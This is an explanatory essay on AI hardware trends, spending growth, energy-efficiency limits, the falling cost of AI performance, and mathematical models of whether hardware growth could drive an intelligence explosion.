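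AI calculations are repetitive and easy to divide among chips. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that many slow reversible chips can use less energy than a few fast ones doing the same work. If each reversible chip ran at a tenth of the speed and used a tenth of the energy per operation, ten of them would match one fast chip and cut its electricity bill by 90%. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. If reversible chips cost the same, a buyer would spend $270,000 more on hardware to save $2,700 on electricity. Savings on cooling would help, but reversible chips would have to be far cheaper, or power far scarcer, for them to be worth buying.

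Reversible chips are at an early stage. In August 2025, Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire Computing, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That saving equals about half a doubling in energy efficiency, or 16 months of ordinary progress. eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy* reports that the company concentrated on the power supply for its first chip and kept the logic simple, with circuits for shifting and adding numbers. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes Vaire's early silicon as a proof of concept rather than a commercial product.

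Simulations suggest that larger savings are possible. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) reports energy savings of up to about fivefold over ordinary circuits, at reduced speeds and raised voltages. A fivefold saving equals about six years of progress at the usual rate. Part of the remaining loss occurs because a transistor stops conducting before all the charge has returned to the supply, and running the circuit more slowly does not prevent this. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) gives an energy budget for a superconducting reversible circuit that recycles about 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next, but such a circuit also needs a refrigerator.

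### Candidates to succeed silicon transistors

The nearest candidate is a chip technology that stacks silicon transistors vertically, which IBM presented in June 2026. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that it has nearly twice the density of IBM's 2021 technology, is up to 70% more energy efficient, and could reach the market within about five years. A 70% gain over the five years between the two announcements is only 11% a year. Chip designers can add to that with better circuits, but stacking alone would not keep efficiency doubling every 2.6 years.

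Carbon nanotubes and materials a few atoms thick could allow smaller transistors that leak less. In 2019 researchers at MIT built a working 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors. In 2025 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai built a 32-bit processor from about 5,900 transistors made of molybdenum disulfide, which is three atoms thick. Complete processors are stronger evidence than single devices, but these two have transistor counts typical of silicon chips from the 1970s. Matching the H100 would take several million times as many transistors, nearly all of which would have to work.

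Superconducting devices carry current without resistance, but they have to be very cold. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a memory bit that stores information in a tiny whirlpool of current and switches for an estimated five times the physical minimum. It operates at −269°C, about 4 kelvins, where Landauer's limit is roughly 72 times lower than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator that releases its heat at room temperature multiplies the total energy by the ratio of the two temperatures:

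$$kT_{\text{cold}}\ln 2\times\frac{T_{\text{room}}}{T_{\text{cold}}} = kT_{\text{room}}\ln 2.$$

Cooling therefore cannot get around Landauer's limit, but it could still be worthwhile because the device is so much closer to the limit than silicon is. If five times the minimum means five times Landauer's limit, and a real refrigerator needs ten times the ideal energy, switching one bit would take 50 times the room-temperature limit, compared with about a million times for an ordinary transistor. This figure excludes the wires and control circuits that a usable memory needs. *A tiny superconducting sandwich could help computers use less energy* (Mullen, 2026) describes another superconducting device that can store data and control signals, but it too is a component rather than a computer.

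Light already carries data between chips and could replace some of the wires that waste a lot of energy. It is less suited to logic, because beams of light pass through each other almost unaffected, so one beam cannot easily switch another. Quantum computers can solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers, but they offer no general speed-up for everyday arithmetic.

None of these demonstrations is a complete processor that outperforms current silicon. This doesn't prove that the trend will end, since the first transistors, built in 1947, took more than a decade to replace vacuum tubes. If silicon has about 20 years of efficiency gains left, a successor has time to mature, but it would probably have to be based on a technology that already works in a laboratory or is discovered in the next several years.

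## How much of today's growth is better technology and how much is spending?

AI companies are adding computing power much faster than chips improve, because they also spend more on chips every year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Performance per dollar has grown only 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The computing power that buyers get equals the money they spend times performance per dollar, so spending must have grown by about

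$$\frac{2.5}{1.49} \approx 1.7\text{-fold a year}.$$

This figure is rough because the two series cover different periods. Over 2024 and 2025 alone, performance per dollar roughly doubled, or grew 1.4-fold a year, which would put spending growth at 1.8-fold a year. Direct measures of spending show similar growth. Epoch AI finds that the five cloud companies known as hyperscalers (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) have increased their capital expenditure, or spending on buildings and equipment, by about 70% a year since 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives about the same rate for Nvidia's AI sales after their jump in 2023.

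Better technology accounts for about 44% of the growth in AI chip sales, and spending accounts for the other 56%. Technology's share is the logarithm of 1.49 divided by the logarithm of 2.5, because growth factors multiply and their logarithms therefore add. If performance per dollar had grown at its long-run rate of 32% a year, technology's share would have been 30%.

Training depends even more on spending. The compute used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Companies buy better chips, but they also use more of them at once and run them for longer. The largest machines show a similar pattern. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that performance doubled every nine months while hardware cost doubled every year.

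| What is growing | Compute per year | Spending per year | Compute per dollar per year | Technology's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.49-fold | 44% |
| AI supercomputers | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 1.26-fold | 25% |
| Training of leading models | 5-fold | 3.5-fold | 1.43-fold | 22% |

Our World in Data reports that about half of the notable AI models in Epoch AI's database have no training compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. Among models with estimates, training compute has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so rapid growth began long before ChatGPT.

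Better technology contributed much more to growth in earlier decades. Hilbert and López found that computing capacity grew 58% a year from 1986 to 2007. Koh and Magee's growth rate for calculations per dollar would account for about two-thirds of that, and Nordhaus's faster rate would account for all of it.

Much of the recent boom came from selling more chips. According to the data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Nvidia sold about 57,000 H100 and H200 chips, which use the same processor, in the first quarter of 2023 and 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024, a 14-fold increase in eighteen months. Some buyers were switching from the older A100, but Nvidia sold only about $0.7 billion of those in the first quarter of 2023, compared with nearly $20 billion of H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024.

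Growth in newer products is more of a mix of higher shipments and better chips. According to Epoch AI, the number of Google TPU chips shipped by Broadcom rose 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. The average chip shipped was therefore about 21% more powerful.

### If spending levelled off

If spending stayed constant, the computing power sold each year would grow only as fast as performance per dollar. It would double every 1.7 years instead of every nine months, or every 2.5 years if performance per dollar improved at its long-run rate. The world's total stock of AI chips would grow faster than that for a while, because the stock is small compared with current annual sales. The table assumes that sales grew 2.5-fold a year until spending levelled off, and that no one retires old chips.

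| Years from now | Yearly sales, spending keeps growing | Yearly sales, flat spending | Total stock, flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 3 | 16-fold | 3.3-fold | 5.2-fold |
| 5 | 98-fold | 7.3-fold | 12.6-fold |

After five years, companies would be buying about a thirteenth as much new computing power as they would on the current trend, but they would still own far more than they do today. A one-time halving of spending would be less serious, because better chips would make up for it in 1.7 years.

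Analysts' forecasts closely resemble the flat case. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion through 2030. But analysts have been too cautious recently. The Next Web (2026) reports that their forecast for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

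### Can companies keep paying?

The hyperscalers used to pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses generated. That cash has grown about 23% a year, far more slowly than their capital expenditure. Epoch AI extended both trends and found that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. Starting the cash-flow trend from a different date moves the overall crossover by only about a quarter.

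A company can pass this point and still report a profit. If it buys $10 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, it pays the $10 billion now but subtracts only $2 billion a year from its profits. It still needs to find the cash. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year even though its operating cash flow rose 30%, according to The Next Web. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. FactSet (2026) also lists large leasing deals as a source of funding.

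Outside money can cover the gap for several years, but the gap would widen quickly. If spending equals cash flow in 2026 and both trends continue, spending will be about 3.6 times cash flow in 2030. To keep funding the gap, lenders and shareholders would have to believe that AI would soon earn much more than it does now.

Epoch AI concluded in a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that spending is revenue for cloud companies, so their cash flow could grow faster. But it also makes them more dependent on a few customers, who themselves depend partly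 on investors.

### Factories, electricity and planning permission

Factory capacity limits how many chips AI companies can buy. According to Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. This 19% annual growth is much slower than the growth in AI spending. In 2024 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC put the cost of its first three factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or roughly $22 billion each. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, so AI companies' budgets are now large enough to pay for new factories.

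Rising factory costs limit growth less directly, by leaving very few companies able to afford the most advanced factories. Those companies expand cautiously because an idle factory costs almost as much as a running one. The supply of main memory also depends on three manufacturers, according to a note from the investment bank Jefferies reported in New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). During shortages, such as the recent ones of memory and advanced packaging, some of the extra spending goes into higher prices instead of more computing. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May.

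Electricity use equals computing power divided by energy efficiency, so if computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, electricity use grows about 1.8-fold. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew faster, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the power used by the state of New York. If the figure were 30 gigawatts in 2026, growth of 1.8-fold a year would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2030, roughly two-thirds of the United States' average electricity use.

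The price of that electricity is a minor problem. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $0.9 billion a year to operate, so even doubling that cost would add little to the $38 billion its owner has already spent. Getting the electricity in time is harder, because power stations and transmission lines can take longer to build than data centres. Some developers install their own gas turbines for this reason.

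Local opposition can cause further delay. Residents object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, and some have gone to court. In August 2025, a judge in Virginia voided the rezoning for a planned data centre complex of about 2,100 acres. Developers can often move to another site, so opposition probably slows construction more than it reduces the total eventually built, unless many places refuse at once.

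A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, which forces companies to decide early but doesn't cap the growth rate. With spending growing 1.7-fold a year, they have to start building now for a market about three times as large as today's. The delay also makes near-term computing capacity fairly predictable. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the most powerful single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current leader, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no larger site opens first, the doubling time will lengthen to about eleven months.

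### Will the growth last until 2030?

Epoch AI's November dashboard concludes that the trends "appear set to continue through 2030", but Epoch's May analysis argues that the leading developers' growth in compute is unsustainable unless the world "fundamentally changes soon".

The May analysis focuses on companies whose computing power has been growing faster than the industry's. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total stock of computing power tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the stock and these rates continued, they would have 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only about as fast as the industry.

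For the whole industry to grow fourfold a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year (4 / 1.49). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, more than 15% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Even maintaining the industry's present 2.5-fold growth would take about $4.7 trillion in 2030, four times what analysts forecast.

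Training costs raise a similar problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the largest training run with a published estimate, at about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At 40% of an H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, this would take about 650 million chip-hours, or $1.3 billion at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Four more years of 3.5-fold annual growth would bring the cost of one run to nearly $200 billion. A company could pay that only if it expected the model to earn more than any software product has.

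Demand doesn't seem to be limiting growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing 3- to 4-fold a year and demand for them about 10-fold. Spending in the first quarter of 2026 was $156.1 billion, almost exactly the $155.1 billion that Epoch AI had projected. Growth in chip sales may have slowed since 2024, but Epoch AI finds the slowdown statistically insignificant, and its data do not yet include Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

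Rapid growth looks likely for another year or two because companies have already committed to much of the construction. The case for 2.5-fold growth to 2030 is weaker because it depends on AI revenue that does not exist yet. Fivefold growth in training compute is even harder to sustain for that long.

### The falling cost of a given AI performance

Better software can make AI cheaper even with the same chips and the same budget. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For each score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, they calculated the lowest cost at which any model could reach it at different dates over three years.

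The rate varied with the task, from 7–10-fold a year on games to 16–19-fold on mathematics. For example, an OpenAI model released in January 2025 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall. At 1.49-fold a year, cheaper hardware alone would have cut the price to about 17 cents.

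The 13-fold fall over a year is the product of a 1.49-fold gain in chip performance per dollar and an 8.7-fold gain from everything else. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 16% of the fall. This share may be too low because it counts only arithmetic. Li's figures show a 77% rise in agent work per unit of arithmetic. If that rise came entirely from better hardware and applied to these benchmarks, hardware would explain about 38% of the fall. Other causes would still have to provide a nearly fivefold gain.

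Smaller models probably account for a large part of the fall in cost. If better training lets a model match the score of one with ten times as many weights, it costs roughly a tenth as much to run on the same chip. Developers can also cut costs by serving more users at once, using numbers with fewer bits, and reducing the number of tokens a model needs to reach an answer.

Prices can also fall without technical progress. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance fell 75-fold a year when that level was new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies first charge a premium that competition later removes. If a developer started by charging five times its costs and two years later charged only its costs, the shrinking markup would lower prices 2.2-fold a year over those two years and then have no further effect. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting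 on the article, objected that AI companies may also be selling at a loss with investors' money. The slower rate is therefore probably a better guide to lasting progress, although it comes from older levels of performance.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To estimate how much of this came from better algorithms, it looked only at open models, where competition leaves less room for high margins, and divided out the falling price of hardware. That left a gain of about threefold a year.

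Other methods give very different results. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality using benchmark scores. The adjusted price per token fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, increased token use faster than the price per token fell.

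These results can probably all be true. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu follows prices across the market, where many customers keep moving to newer models that use more tokens. A customer who needs only last year's performance can save a great deal by switching to a cheaper model, but one who always wants the best model may save nothing.

Benchmarks add uncertainty because some of their questions may have leaked into training data. When Zhu excluded the suspect benchmarks, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the rate of price change moved by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of 1.6. Roodman and Bye's figure also depends on benchmark scores, so it could have a similar error.

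The effect of a spending freeze depends heavily on which estimate is right. If spending grows 1.7-fold a year and the cost of an answer of fixed quality falls 13-fold, the world can buy about 22 times as many such answers each year. With flat spending, it could still buy 13 times as many. On Zhu's price per token, a freeze would cut annual growth from 3.5-fold to 2.1-fold, so spending accounts for a much larger share of that growth. Software progress could also slow if developers had less new computing power for experiments.

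## Would exponential hardware growth cause an intelligence explosion by itself?

Hardware that improves by the same percentage every year does not produce an intelligence explosion by itself. An explosion requires each improvement to make the next one come faster, and a steady trend does not do this. I. J. Good's original argument includes this feedback, but it does not depend on a trend in hardware.

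### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

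Good deliberately left transistors and diodes out of the paper and treated hardware mainly as a cost. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, so cheaper parts would make the first machine affordable. The engineer B. V. Bowden had objected on television in 1962 that a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since people can already make new brains by having children. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no evidence that doubling the cost would produce so large a gain in intelligence.

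Chalmers divides the argument for an intelligence explosion into three premises: AI will match human intelligence, soon exceed it, and then go far beyond it. He supports the second premise partly by pointing out that computer technology keeps advancing, and steady hardware growth can provide that advance. The third premise requires the feedback loop Good described, in which intelligent machines design even more intelligent ones.

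Feedback alone is not enough for an intelligence explosion, because the improvements could shrink. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent, that machine designs one 5% better, and the gains keep halving. Every machine can design a better one, as Good's argument requires, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

### Three models of growth

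Let $H$ be the performance of hardware. If engineers improve it at a constant rate $r$, then $dH/dt = rH$, and growth is exponential. Engineers may well use better computers to design the next ones, but if the growth rate is still constant, $r$ already includes that help.

For an explosion, the percentage growth rate has to rise with $H$, as it does in Ord's growth equation when the exponent is above one:

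$$\frac{dH}{dt} = kH^{1+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is positive and measures the strength of the feedback. Dividing by $H^{1+\varepsilon}$ and integrating from time zero gives

$$\frac{H_0^{-\varepsilon}-H^{-\varepsilon}}{\varepsilon} = kt.$$

As $H$ grows without limit, $H^{-\varepsilon}$ falls to zero, so the formula becomes infinite at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\varepsilon kH_0^{\varepsilon}}.$$

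Each doubling takes $2^{-\varepsilon}$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes $T_1$ years, adding up the series gives the same date as $T_1/(1-2^{-\varepsilon})$. With a first doubling of two years:

| Feedback $\varepsilon$ | Second doubling | Eight doublings | 23 doublings | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 16 years | 46 years | never |
| 0.1 | 1.9 years | 12.7 years | 23.8 years | 29.9 years |
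| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 6.4 years | 6.8 years | 6.8 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4 years |

Conventional silicon can become more energy-efficient by roughly eight doublings, and Landauer's limit is roughly 23 doublings away. With weak feedback, hardware would reach the silicon limit only about three years sooner than on the steady trend. The strength of the feedback therefore matters much more than whether the formula has a singularity. Nagy and colleagues' fits to past data cannot determine how strong the feedback is, because they do not identify what caused the acceleration.

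In the third model, capability $C$ rises with the logarithm of computation:

$$C = a\log_2 H.$$

Each doubling of $H$ adds the same amount, $a$, to capability. If hardware doubles every two years, capability rises by $a$ every two years, so exponential growth in hardware produces linear growth in capability.

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) questions Good's argument using the example of computer chess, where programs' Elo ratings rose almost linearly for more than 30 years while computing capacity and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially. But Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent grew exponentially.

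Logarithmic returns do not rule out acceleration either. Suppose AI does the design work and the percentage growth rate of hardware is proportional to capability, $C$. Hardware then follows Ord's equation, $dA/dt = A\log A$, and grows faster than any exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. But the acceleration can be very slow. If capability is measured by the number of doublings so far, and there have been 30, the growth rate doubles only after 30 more. If hardware initially doubles every two years, that takes about 42 years.

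### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI models have also shown roughly linear progress on an index while the computation behind them grew exponentially. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains the method, which gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$. The expected score, ignoring lucky guesses, is

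$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty scores 27%, a model at that difficulty scores 50%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results together, which makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 that month, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Jaeho Lee reports a later score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Over the same period, the computation used to train leading models grew about fivefold a year.

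A fivefold increase is 2.3 doublings, so the index gained about six points for each doubling of training compute. But the best models without reasoning had gained only six points a year, or 2.6 points per doubling, while compute grew at the same long-run rate. The index is therefore not simply the logarithm of training compute, partly because software also improved. Epoch AI estimated that the compute developers needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year. Reasoning models also use more computation when answering, which training compute does not include.

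The change of pace may come partly from the tests. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. The same improvement raises scores more on a steeper benchmark, and the index corrects for this properly only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration in three of four measures. The fourth showed none, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

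Usefulness may not rise linearly with the index. When Epoch AI launched the index, it reported that a five-point rise roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an independent evaluator of AI. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If that relationship still held, a rise of 14 points a year would mean 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold increase in the time horizon.

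Neither measure is obviously right. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that single update would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined, according to the essay on measurement. Time horizons may grow exponentially simply because harder tasks take people exponentially longer.

Usefulness can also depend on thresholds. An autopilot that makes the right decision 99% of the time is useless, while a system that makes a scientific breakthrough in 1% of its attempts could be very valuable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. The index does not measure how much faster research goes for each added point, which is what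 matters for an intelligence explosion.

### Solomonoff's equations

Solomonoff modelled that missing link directly, by writing the loop between cheaper computing and more researchers as two equations. In his 1985 model, $c$ is the size of the computer science community, including AI researchers, relative to the human community at the start. Computing power per dollar is $x$, and $R$ is the rate of spending on AI researchers:

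$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = Ac.$$

Solomonoff set $A = (\ln 2)/4$, so that a community of the original size halves the cost every four years. Dividing the second equation by the first shows how $x$ depends on $c$, and substituting the result back gives

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R+\frac{A(c^2-1)}{2}.$$

For large $c$, growth is proportional to $c^2$, which is the case $\varepsilon = 1$. $R = 1$ means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy as many AI researchers as there were human ones. The formula then becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes about 21. Spending matters surprisingly little because most of the growth comes from falling costs.

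Nearly all the growth also comes at the end. With $R = 0.1$, the research community takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold, but it reaches 100 times its original size only a year later. Solomonoff thought a hundredfold increase was realistic, though infinite growth was not.

The second equation is hard to reconcile with the history of chips. If the growth rate were proportional to the number of researchers, the 18-fold increase in research effort that Bloom and colleagues found between 1971 and 2014 should have made chip density grow 18 times as fast. Its growth rate did not change. We can allow for this by letting progress get harder as computing improves:

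$$\frac{d\ln x}{dt} = Acx^{-\varphi}.$$

Chip density rose about 3.4-million-fold over that period, so a constant growth rate requires $3.4\text{ million}^{\varphi} = 18$, or $\varphi \approx 0.19$. Growth in $c$ then eventually becomes proportional to $c^{2/(1+\varphi)}$, or about $c^{1.7}$. The exponent is still above one, so there is still a singularity, but with $R = 0.1$ it arrives after about 14.5 years instead of 11. The singularity disappears only if $\varphi$ is at least 1, meaning that the number of researchers needed for steady progress rises at least in proportion to performance.

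Harder research therefore delays Solomonoff's explosion but doesn't prevent it, as long as AI researchers are as cheap and plentiful as he assumed. He later thought he might have underestimated their hardware cost by a factor of three to ten. If that cost halves every four years, the delay would be 6 to 13 years. But he also thought he had probably overestimated the size of the machine needed, because the parts of one machine can share ideas much more fully than separate people can.

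### Designers that speed up with their chips

The simpler speed argument that Chalmers relays, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, comes from a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky. If the first doubling takes two years, the time elapsed after $n$ doublings is

$$4(1-2^{-n})\ \text{years},$$

which never exceeds four. Chalmers adds that each generation might also be 10% more intelligent. Eight generations would then make the machines 256 times as fast but only 2.1 times as intelligent, in a little under four years. He accepts that physics rules out infinitely many generations, but argues that human thought is probably nowhere near the physical limits, so machines could go far beyond it first.

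Human engineers produced the historical trend, and they did not think twice as fast whenever chips doubled in speed. If an engineer spends a fifth of the time waiting for computers, infinitely fast computers would make that engineer only 25% faster. The speed argument starts from the growth rate that people achieved and relies on all the work behind it speeding up with the hardware.

Yudkowsky no longer endorses the original argument from hardware trends. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagines giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from ten years in the future, and doubts that this would speed up Moore's law tenfold. The thought experiment involves human engineers, so it does not show what would happen if the engineers themselves ran on the new chips.

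Even AI engineers would have to wait for factories. Suppose each generation needs one year of fabrication and testing that faster thinking can't shorten:

| Generation | Design time | Fabrication and testing | Finished after | Finished without the delay | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 1 year | 3 years | 2 years | 2-fold |
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 5 years | 3 years | 4-fold |
| 3 | 6 months | 1 year | 6.5 years | 3.5 years | 8-fold |
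| 4 | 3 months | 1 year | 7.75 years | 3.75 years | 16-fold |
| 10 | 1.4 days | 1 year | 14 years | just under 4 years | 1,024-fold |

The total time for $n$ generations is now $n+4(1-2^{-n})$ years. Design time soon becomes negligible, the doubling time settles at one year, and growth is exponential again. Human designers working at a constant speed would need three years per generation, so AI designers would eventually triple the pace, which is a large but one-time gain.

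The size of the gain depends on how long fabrication and testing take compared with the design work. If they took five weeks, performance would eventually double about ten times a year.

A supporter of the speed argument could reply that fast designers, with a year to wait between generations, could look for improvements larger than a doubling. If successive generations improved performance twofold, fourfold, eightfold and so on, growth would be faster than exponential, though performance would still be finite at every date. AI could also shorten the delay by improving the factories. If each generation cut the delay by 20%, the delays would add up to five years, and the infinite series of generations would finish in nine. The delay therefore prevents a singularity only if it cannot shrink below some minimum. Physical processes such as depositing and etching the layers of a chip take time,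 but nobody knows how far below the present cycle that minimum lies.

### A smooth curve or a separate event?

Kurzweil expects exponential growth already under way to lead to the singularity. Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil* lists his milestones: $1,000 buys 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second in 2020, machines match human intelligence by 2030, and by 2045 technical progress is too fast for unenhanced people to follow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly said in July 2026 that the singularity had begun but was part of one exponential curve with no single tipping point.

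The hardware forecast was too optimistic, at least for AI chips. At its 2023 price of $30,000, an Nvidia H100 provided about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> 16-bit operations per second for each $1,000, about 1/300 of the level forecast for 2020. Gaming chips provide more operations per dollar, so the gap was smaller for an ordinary buyer. At the recent growth rate of 49% a year, a 300-fold gap would take about 14 years to close.

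A delay does not refute the smooth-curve view. A more serious objection is that an exponential has no special date, because it rises by the same percentage every year. Kurzweil can fairly answer that human ability stays roughly fixed, so a smooth curve crosses it at a definite time, and the crossing could transform society without any bend in the curve. But he then needs evidence that intelligence increases with computing power, which a chart of calculations per dollar doesn't provide.

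Others treat the explosion as a separate event that hardware only makes possible. Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularized the word "singularity", argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that steady hardware progress would let people create greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030. Progress would become much faster only after that, because the new intelligence would be driving it. Vinge's account is closer to Good's argument than Kurzweil's curve is, since the rate of progress changes when the researchers change.

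Hardware could still determine how large an intelligence explosion is. Suppose the necessary software arrives ten years late, while computing per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year. The same budget would then run 54 times as many AI researchers from the first day as it would have without the delay. A long wait for software could therefore make the change more abrupt, although it would not create the feedback. This holds only if developers can find the software without the extra hardware, which is doubtful if research depends on large experiments.

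### The sceptics

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis rejects the singularity because he thinks growth in nature and society follows S-curves. He is surely right that no physical quantity becomes infinite. The history of computing also supports him, since individual products, clock speeds and several kinds of storage have followed S-curves.

But an S-curve can contain an explosion. Take the case $\varepsilon = 1$ and add a ceiling a million times above the starting level:

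$$\frac{dH}{dt} = kH^2\left(1-\frac{H}{K}\right).$$

If the first doubling takes two years, $H$ reaches half its ceiling in about four years. The curve levels off only after performance has risen 500,000-fold. Modis's best reply is that the ceiling may be much lower than that, and that its position cannot be determined from early data. But that uncertainty also means he cannot rule out an explosion.

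In the model in Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), whether a singularity occurs depends mainly on how easily information can replace conventional inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the two inputs start out equally important and computing grows a thousandfold while everything else stays fixed. In the standard formula, output rises about 266-fold if the elasticity is 2, but only twofold if it is 0.5, because the scarce conventional inputs limit production.

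If information can take over production, several trends should appear as a singularity approaches. Nordhaus compared them with the data:

| Expected sign | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising by about half a percentage point a year, so it needed roughly another century |
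| Capital becomes very cheap | Prices outside computing were falling slowly |
| Capital grows relative to output | It was falling slightly |
| Information dominates the capital stock | Its share was rising, but needed more than a century |

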